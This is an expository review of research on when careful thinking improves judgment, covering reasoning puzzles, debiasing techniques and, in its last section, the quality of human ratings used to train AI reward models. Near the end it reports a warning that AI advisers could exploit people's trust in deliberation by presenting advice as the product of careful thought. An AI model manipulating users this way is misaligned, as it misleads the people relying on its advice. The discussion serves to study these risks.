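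Careful thought may help more with reading people's feelings. In *Trust Your Gut or Think Carefully?*, Ma-Kellams and Lerner compared intuition and careful thinking. In one of their experiments, as Danvers describes it, some participants recalled a time when intuition had served them well, and others recalled a time when careful thinking had. They then took part in mock interviews and rated their partner's mood. Those who had recalled careful thinking were more accurate. An interview gives careful thinkers more evidence of the other person's mood than a short video does.

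### What deliberation has to work with

Deliberation seems most useful when people can check an answer step by step. In a tactical chess position, a player can imagine the opponent's reply and see that a tempting move loses a bishop. Long-term plans are harder to refute this way, which probably explains why the players in Raab and colleagues' study gained less from deliberation in strategic positions. Someone who has guessed that a stranger likes children has no steps to check.

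People also need relevant knowledge to recognize a mistake. The results for residents and for easier skin conditions support this, but Moxley's weaker players improved too, and Lawson, Larrick and Soll found no sign that an instruction to reflect mainly helped people who knew the relevant rule. Perhaps a minimum of knowledge is enough. A club player knows far less than a grandmaster but can still tell when a bishop is under attack.

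Whether people can still inspect the information also seems to matter. Chess players and exam takers can look at the position or the question again and notice something they missed. People choosing among apartments from memory and witnesses describing a robber they had seen 20 minutes earlier could not do this. But chess differs from choosing an apartment in many other ways, so a better test would give doctors the same cases and let only half the doctors look at the scans again while they reflect.

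## Telling people how to reflect

Telling the residents in Norman's trial to be careful did not help them, but Mamede's more specific procedure has often helped doctors. Perhaps the extra time matters less than what people do with it. Psychologists have tested this on problems with known answers by comparing delays, payments, instructions and short lessons.

### Fourteen techniques compared

Isler and Yilmaz (2022) made the broadest comparison, in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*. They randomly assigned 3,667 people in the UK to 18 groups of about 200. Eight groups used techniques meant to make people reflect, six used ones meant to make them rely on intuition, two answered every problem twice, and two were controls. Everyone worked on the same five problems: the three from Frederick's original test, one on whether a conclusion about roses followed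 from its premises, and one like the Linda problem.

Two groups received training. In the long version, people tried three other problems, each illustrating a common bias, and read an explanation after each one. They then wrote four sentences about what they had learned. The short version gave only the right answers. Both groups later saw an on-screen reminder to pause and reconsider their first answer. Other groups had to explain each answer in writing, earned 20 pence for each right answer, or had to wait before answering.

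| Technique | Problems solved, out of 5 | Median time on the problems | Difference from controls, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls) | 2.2 | about 90 seconds | |
| Long training | 3.2 | 127 seconds | +0.58 |
| Short training | 2.7 | 113 seconds | +0.31 |
| Written justification | 2.5 | 389 seconds | +0.19 |
| Payment for right answers | 2.5 | 105 seconds | +0.18 |
| Recalling a time when careful reasoning worked | 2.3 | 109 seconds | +0.06 |
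| Forced delay, 20 seconds | 2.3 | 139 seconds | +0.02 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.3 | 105 seconds | +0.01 |
| Forced delay, 10 seconds | 2.2 | 100 seconds | −0.01 |
| Recalling a time when intuition worked | 2.2 | 97 seconds | −0.05 |
| Memorizing an easier pattern | 1.9 | 78 seconds | −0.19 |
| Memorizing a harder pattern | 1.9 | 79 seconds | −0.23 |
| Time limit, 10 seconds | 1.6 | 44 seconds | −0.38 |
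| Time limit, 5 seconds | 1.5 | 37 seconds | −0.46 |
| Instruction to rely on emotion | 1.4 | 76 seconds | −0.53 |

People who had to wait 20 seconds spent slightly longer on the problems than people who had the long training, but solved almost one fewer problem. The training itself took about five minutes, so the improvement did require extra time. The training used different kinds of problems from the test, so people had not simply learned the answers.

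The evidence for payment and written justification is weaker. Both effects were small, and each was significant against only one of the two control groups when Isler and Yilmaz compared it with each group separately. Justification has better support from an earlier experiment with 1,748 people, described in *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020). That experiment used trick questions that relied less on maths, such as what place you are in if you pass the person in second place (second, though first is tempting). Justification raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations compared with a group that did nothing beforehand. However, justifying answers is slow, and other studies have found that it makes no difference or does harm, as when people give reasons for liking a poster.

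Hurrying people lowered their scores more than most of the reflection techniques raised them. Comparing a 5-second limit with a 20-second delay will therefore show a substantial difference (0.48 standard deviations here), even though the delay has almost no effect. Many of the experiments on cooperation and moral dilemmas made this kind of comparison without a group that answered at its own pace, so any difference they found may have come from hurrying people rather than from reflection.

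The instruction to rely on emotion lowered scores most. Some people may have chosen the tempting answer because they thought the researchers wanted it, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that emotion clouded anyone's reasoning.

### How long people have to wait

People in the control groups took about 18 seconds per problem, so a 10-second delay wouldn't slow most people down, and a 20-second delay would add little. A longer delay might work better.

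In *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) made one group wait a minute before answering each of six problems. That group got 49% of answers right, compared with 43% for people who set their own pace and 36% for people who had a 30-second limit. With 598 people divided among the three groups, the benefit of waiting was uncertain. It was clearly significant when the researchers treated every answer as a separate observation, but narrowly missed significance when they compared people's total scores. It also appeared only among men, in an analysis the researchers had not planned.

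This result does not really contradict the comparison of techniques. Waiting a minute produced a gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. The estimate for the 20-second delay was 0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.17, so the shorter delay could have had an effect almost as large.

| Delay | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 20 seconds | Five reasoning problems (Isler and Yilmaz) | No effect detected |
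| 20 seconds, but people could answer early | Four trick questions (Isler and colleagues) | No effect detected |
| 40 to 60 seconds | Philosophical cases (Kneer and colleagues) | No effect detected |
| 60 seconds | Six reasoning problems (Bilancini and colleagues) | 49% right instead of 43% |
| 15 minutes | Offers of money | People rejected fewer offers |

The last row comes from an ultimatum game experiment that Isler and Yilmaz cite. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People who feel insulted by a low offer often reject it. They did so less often after waiting 15 minutes, perhaps because their anger had faded. Waiting may therefore change a decision without any reasoning, although accepting a low offer is not clearly the better choice.

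### Paying people to think harder

If people get reasoning problems wrong because thinking is unpleasant, a large enough reward should overcome their reluctance. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. They randomly assigned sessions of students to a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the typical student's monthly income.

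The students worked on several kinds of problem. One was to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. At her age, 1% of women have it. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. Of every 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it test positive, so her chance of having cancer is only about 8%. Most people guess far too high. An easier version gave numbers of women instead of percentages and included a diagram. The researchers also used two versions of the Wason card task, one about numbers and colours and the other about whether people in a bar were old enough to drink.

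| Problem | Time per question, small bonus | Time per question, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change with large bonus, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 seconds | 213 seconds | 38% | +9.9 |
| Probabilities, as percentages | 303 seconds | 445 seconds | 11% | −2.7 |
| Probabilities, as numbers of people | 369 seconds | 560 seconds | 25% | +7.5 |
| Cards, numbers and colours | 175 seconds | 227 seconds | 19% | −4.8 |
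| Cards, drinking age | 106 seconds | 135 seconds | 59% | +2.8 |

The large bonus made students spend 39% longer on average, but only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. The results rule out gains of more than about 4 points on the two hardest problems, but gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible on the easier versions.

The students also took a test of anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on an estimate. They used their phone number and year of birth to produce a number close to either 20 or 80. They then said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated the time. Although the number was obviously arbitrary, raising it by 10 raised the estimate by about 5 minutes on average, whichever bonus was on offer.

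Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and economics students to predict the results. The forecasters expected the large bonus to improve performance by about 25% on average, and most of their errors were overestimates of its effect.

This is probably because many students did not know how to approach the harder problems. Anyone who checks the answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem can see that it is wrong. But a student who has overlooked how rare breast cancer is can check the arithmetic repeatedly without finding a mistake. This fits the earlier evidence that knowing the relevant rule is important. The students' confidence also barely changed with the bonus. They may have realized that the extra effort was not helping much, or they may have been so sure of their answers that they saw little to correct.

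### Considering the opposite

An instruction can instead direct people's effort towards what they are likely to miss. Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why one's first judgment might be wrong. The best-known test of this technique followed a 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017) recounts that participants became more convinced of their original view even when they read evidence against it.

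Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the experiment with different instructions. They told some people to be as objective as possible and to weigh the evidence like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Only the second instruction reduced the bias. The same strategy reduced bias in an experiment on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Someone who suspects that a new colleague is shy, for example, may ask only about situations in which most people feel shy.

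The appeal to fairness probably failed because people already thought they were being fair. Asking about the opposite result gives them a way to check. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who dismisses a study for comparing only a few states can ask whether the same flaw would have bothered them if the study had found a deterrent effect.

The original bias may be less common than its fame suggests. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) found that people only occasionally move from a moderate view to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence. If so, there is usually less bias to correct, but this does not affect the comparison between the two instructions.

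Considering the opposite has also reduced overconfidence. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions became more realistic after they listed reasons why the answers might be wrong. Listing reasons in favour did not help, presumably because people had already thought of those.

A similar explanation applies to anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer argue in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. A person who has just considered 80 minutes may think mainly about how far Jupiter is from the Sun, and thinking harder may only produce more facts of the same kind. The researchers asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against an anchor, which then had less influence on their estimates. A second study found that the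 effects of the anchor and the counterarguments were additive, so counterarguments seem to offset an anchor's effect without removing it.

### Too many reasons

People who look for reasons against a judgment may conclude that it was right if they struggle to find any. This can happen with hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable all along once it is known. People who struggle to imagine how events could have gone differently may conclude that the outcome was predictable, even though the exercise ought to reduce the bias.

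Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested this in two studies, reported in *When Debiasing Backfires*. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who had to list ten found the task difficult, and their bias increased. They had thought of more alternatives than the other group, but seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few.

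*Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a follow-up about a college football game and the 2000 American presidential election, tested this explanation. Listing twelve alternatives again increased the bias, but the bias tended to decrease when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Someone who thinks "I don't know much about football" has no reason to conclude from the difficulty that the result was inevitable.

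The practical lesson is to ask for only two or three good reasons. A form that requires ten objections to a plan could make the planners more confident in it, especially if the last few objections are weak. But the experiments measured how predictable past events seemed, so it is a guess that the same holds for plans.

### Averaging two estimates

When a question calls for a number, people can average their first and second guesses instead of deciding which is better. For example, light takes about 43 minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. If someone guesses 30 minutes and then 60, the average is 45, which is closer than either guess. If both guesses are too high, say 60 and then 70, the average of 65 is better than the second guess but worse than the first.

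How much averaging helps depends on whether the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same way. Suppose that both have the same mean squared error, *m*, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ, where any bias that they share counts towards ρ. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its mean square is

(*m* + *m* + 2ρ*m*) / 4 = *m*(1 + ρ) / 2

If ρ is 1, the two estimates have the same error, and averaging them doesn't reduce it. At ρ = 0.8, averaging reduces the mean squared error by 10%, and at ρ = 0.4 by 30%. Squaring exaggerates these gains. In the original units, such as minutes, the typical error falls by about 5% and 16% respectively.

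A second estimate that differs from the first is therefore valuable even if it is somewhat less accurate. At ρ = 0.8, averaging the two still beats the first estimate alone as long as the typical error of the second is no more than about 11% larger. At ρ = 0.4, it can be up to 38% larger. But a wild guess chosen only to be different would usually be too inaccurate to help.

Considering the opposite can give people a different but sensible second estimate. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested this by having people estimate the dates of historical events twice. Before the second estimate, some people had to assume their first was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new one. Others just estimated again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more for those who had looked for reasons, but averaging with another person's estimate helped even more, because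 another person knows different things.

Averaging suits questions on which people have partial knowledge and can't check the result. It doesn't help with the bat-and-ball problem, because the average of 10 cents and 5 cents is 7.5 cents, which is wrong. A person who has found the right answer does better to keep it than to average it with the wrong one.

### Training better first answers

Someone who understands a problem may not need to reflect on it next time. Esther Boissin, De Neys and their colleagues have developed short lessons that explain the right answer to a trick problem and why the tempting one is wrong. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested these lessons on 147 French speakers, using problems like the bat and ball, the engineers and boxers, and Linda.

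For the bat-and-ball problem, the lesson used the prices of a banana and an apple to show why the tempting answer is wrong. People in the training group tried three problems of each kind and read an explanation after each one. The control group tried the same problems without explanations. Everyone solved similar problems in the two-response format before and after this practice.

| | First answers correct, before | First answers correct, after | Final answers correct, before | Final answers correct, after |
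|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 38% | 83% | 52% | 84% |
| Control | 33% | 39% | 43% | 44% |

After training, people's hurried answers were almost as accurate as their considered ones. They corrected themselves less often because fewer of their first answers were wrong. They also still solved about 90% of the problems without a trap, so they had not just learned to reject whatever came to mind first.

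Most of the participants had university degrees, and about two-thirds had seen the bat-and-ball problem before. Leaving those people out did not change the conclusions. First answers improved by 45 points in the French study, similar to the 42 points in the earlier results with English speakers.

Such lessons seem to teach people to solve a particular kind of problem, not to judge well in general. In earlier experiments, people who had learned to solve problems like the engineers and boxers did no better on ones like Linda, and vice versa. Isler and Yilmaz's long training did improve performance on problems it had not covered, possibly because it taught people about three biases and reminded them on every screen to reconsider their first answer. Without such reminders, people may not recognize that an unfamiliar problem contains a trap.

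## Considered judgments as training data for AI

To collect preference data for training an AI system, a developer usually shows raters a request and two AI answers, and asks them to pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then adjusts the AI system so that its answers score higher.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gives the standard formula for training a reward model on one choice:

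loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

Here *r* is the model's score for an answer, and σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first answer. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The loss falls as the model scores chosen answers higher relative to rejected ones. The formula doesn't include how the rater decided, so a choice made at a glance counts as much as one made after ten minutes of study.

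The time raters spend on a comparison varies widely. The 19 raters in *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) took a median of 3.0 seconds to choose between two layouts. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two pieces of legal work. Developers can get raters to think more by asking them to write down their reasons or to look at the same pair again.

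*ResponseRank* (2025) treats raters' response times as a sign of how strong their preferences are. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a perceptual task in which people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equal and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. A slow choice may therefore mean that the options were closely matched rather than that the rater was especially careful.

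### The argument for considered judgments

The case for training on considered judgments rests on three premises:

1. Raters' quick judgments contain errors.
2. More thought removes those errors.
3. What remains is what the rater stands by.

If all three are true, developers should use the considered judgment whenever it differs from the quick one. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes something close to this, in which a language model guides users through a reflective conversation before an AI system learns their preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people may come to regret getting what they wanted in the moment, and proposes judging outcomes partly by whether the person still supports them later.

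Quick judgments contain errors. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare AI answers on a screen that blurred the text except where they pointed the mouse. People skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially one they rejected. They often seem to have decided before they finished reading, in which case they would have missed any mistakes in the part they didn't read.

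Disagreement between raters is weaker evidence of error. Wu's raters agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when chance would give 50%, but some of them may have read carefully and judged the answers by different criteria.

### What a second look corrects

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that more thought removes errors. Paid raters answered multiple-choice maths questions, solved problems about the timing of events, and guessed a film review's score out of 10 from its text. They then saw each question again with an earlier answer, which they could change, but got no new information.

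| Task | One rater, first look | One rater, second look | Majority vote, first look | Majority vote, second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct | 83.0% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 97.6% |
| Timing of events, correct | 38.2% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 58.0% |
| Film reviews, mean squared error (lower is better) | 2.43 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.51 |

The second look helped on every task, removing nearly a third of individual raters' mistakes in maths but only about 3% of their mistakes about timing. This is a good reason to prefer considered judgments for maths and other questions with checkable answers. If hurried raters choose a fluent answer with a wrong date over a plain one with the right date, the reward model learns to favour fluency over accuracy.

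However, hiring more raters may be a better use of the money. On all three tasks, a majority vote on first answers beat one rater's second look. That comparison is unfair because the researchers aimed for five raters per question, which costs more than asking one rater twice. But *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes an earlier experiment that compared the two approaches on a fixed budget. Workers justified an answer, read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and then reconsidered. This generally made them more accurate, but buying more labels worked better. Still, voting can't correct a mistake that most raters make, and in the table second looks improved the votes as well.

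Developers may not get the same benefit by asking a language model to reconsider its ratings. When the models that Tao and colleagues tested reconsidered their answers, they barely improved on the maths questions and did worse on the film reviews, though none of these models is among today's strongest.

What raters look at while they think also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people to use online research to check sentences written by an AI system. They took over two minutes per sentence on average and were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers then gave people help from an AI fact-checker on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Search results and quotations made people more accurate. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

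### Asking for reasons and itemized scores

Asking raters to be more analytical can slow them down and give worse results. Yang and colleagues had an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate. Fifty-one lawyers picked the better document in each pair for some tasks, and for others scored each document against detailed criteria written by legal experts. Scoring a document took a median of 4.7 minutes, more than twice as long as comparing a pair. The scores put the better document ahead only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the direct comparisons.

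About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Itemized scoring may have made the documents seem more alike, as it apparently did with college courses.

The lawyers' quick comparisons may be less impressive than they look, because the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues had the weaker documents rewritten to be longer than the better ones, and estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share applies to the whole study, the lawyers would have been right only about 56% of the time without length as a cue. Length may be part of quality in legal work, so favoring longer documents isn't necessarily a bias. The criteria may also have poorly matched the differences between the documents, in which case a more suitable list of criteria would have performed better.

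Asking labellers for written reasons has had mixed results, as it has on reasoning problems. *In Search of Ambiguity* cites an image-labelling experiment in which asking workers for justifications did not make their labels more accurate when nothing further was done with the justifications.

Raters also don't always use extra reading to look for mistakes. In the mouse-tracking study, people who reread part of the text were more likely to agree with other raters, which suggests that rereading helps. But people who read more slowly or went back and forth between the answers were less likely to agree, probably because the choices were close. Of the people who reread anything, 74% returned last to the answer they chose, as if to confirm their decision. De Langis and colleagues did not assign anyone to reread, so we can't tell from these patterns what effect rereading has.

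### Whether raters stand by their judgments

Raters often change their minds within days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI answers again after three days and chose the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The study had a tiny sample and didn't test whether people who think for longer are more consistent.

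Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings express no preference. One person rated the same exchange on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help. Another person rated the harmfulness of two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0, though the requests differed mainly in wording.

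The researchers call the ratings of "Hello" non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but have to give one. Constructed preferences, by contrast, are opinions people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, an AI gave a neutral reply when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person rated it 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Of 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had chosen these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common either type is among all ratings.

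In a data set on harmful requests, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the consistent ones were right, since someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models, and they accept that raters probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

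More thought would help raters who were merely careless. One person gave 47 to a reply that repeated the user's message, and 1 to the same reply on another occasion, probably after reading it properly. But someone with no opinion about "Hello" won't discover one by thinking longer. They may think of a reason, adopt the opinion it supports, and, like the women in the poster experiment, be less happy with their choice a few weeks later.

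It is therefore unclear which judgment counts as the one a rater stands by. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that its standard depends on when people are asked. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* holds that people often form preferences by reflecting, rather than finding ones they already had. If so, the developer's choice of questions to prompt reflection may help determine those preferences.

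### Raters who explained the wrong choice

Wu adapted the choice-blindness method to test whether raters notice when somebody switches their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, they saw a single answer on a new page, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

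People failed to point out 182 of the 200 switches, or 91% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Language models, with some manual checking, then sorted the explanations by which answer they seemed to describe:

| What the person wrote | Share of switches |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit their original choice | 34.5% |
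| Gave reasons that fit the switched answer | 21% |
| Gave only vague reasons, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the wrong answer. In one, a person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Other explanations gave reasons that fit the original choice, which suggests that some people remembered what they had chosen but didn't object. Nine people who never objected during the task described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards.

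Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences. But the computer recorded each person's choice before it switched anything, so the switches wouldn't have affected a developer who trained on the original choices. The experiment shows a problem with relying on written reasons, or on asking raters later to confirm a choice, because people may approve and explain a choice that isn't theirs. It doesn't show that first choices are unreliable. Raters might notice more switches in ordinary work, where they often see both answers throughout.

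In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing some labels in a public data set of 160,800 pairs of answers. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. But the small model's accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred fell by only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of the labels were wrong, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the problem.

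Random labelling errors can narrow the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers without changing which one scores higher. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Under the formula for training reward models, A then scores 1.39 higher. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, 68% will favour A, and the gap falls to 0.75.

Labeling mistakes on close calls did far more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. This is an argument for spending raters' extra time on close calls. But raters are least consistent when they only slightly prefer one answer, so a second look may change the label without improving it.

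Wu also used the small reward models to pick the best of up to 64 AI answers to each of 200 requests. Reversing half of the training labels left them with no information, so the resulting model's picks were no better than random. But its scores for those picks still rose with the number of answers available, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the method was working.

### Credit for looking thoughtful

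Considered judgments may also seem more trustworthy than they are. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports 11 experiments in which about 3,000 people read short descriptions of fast, intuitive thinkers and slow, deliberative ones. People rated the deliberative thinkers as better reasoners even when both kinds had answered 95% of earlier problems correctly. When people bet on who would solve a new problem, 76.8% chose the accurate deliberative thinker and 21.6% chose the equally accurate intuitive one.

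People had the same preference when they had to rate the thinkers within about 6 seconds while remembering a pattern, so the preference itself seems to be intuitive. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4, both now old models, gave similar ratings. De Neys and Raoelison warn that human and AI advisers could exploit this preference by presenting their advice as the product of careful thought. They doubt that the preference extends to trivial questions or matters of taste. Their participants also judged brief descriptions, not real advice.

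People also seem to rate an AI system's answers more highly when it takes longer to respond. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for an AI assistant to start answering. Those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 seconds did. Participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating.

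Such impressions can affect the votes used to rank AI models. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random whether to show a new answer appearing gradually or the stored one all at once. The 265 texts shown both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters also more often called them superficial and incorrect when they appeared at once.

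The visitors may have thought more work had gone into the gradual answers, or found them easier to read. Slowness alone doesn't explain the result, because among answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer did not win detectably more votes. Chen and colleagues didn't vary how long the voters thought, so we don't know whether more careful voters would have judged the text the same way in both cases.
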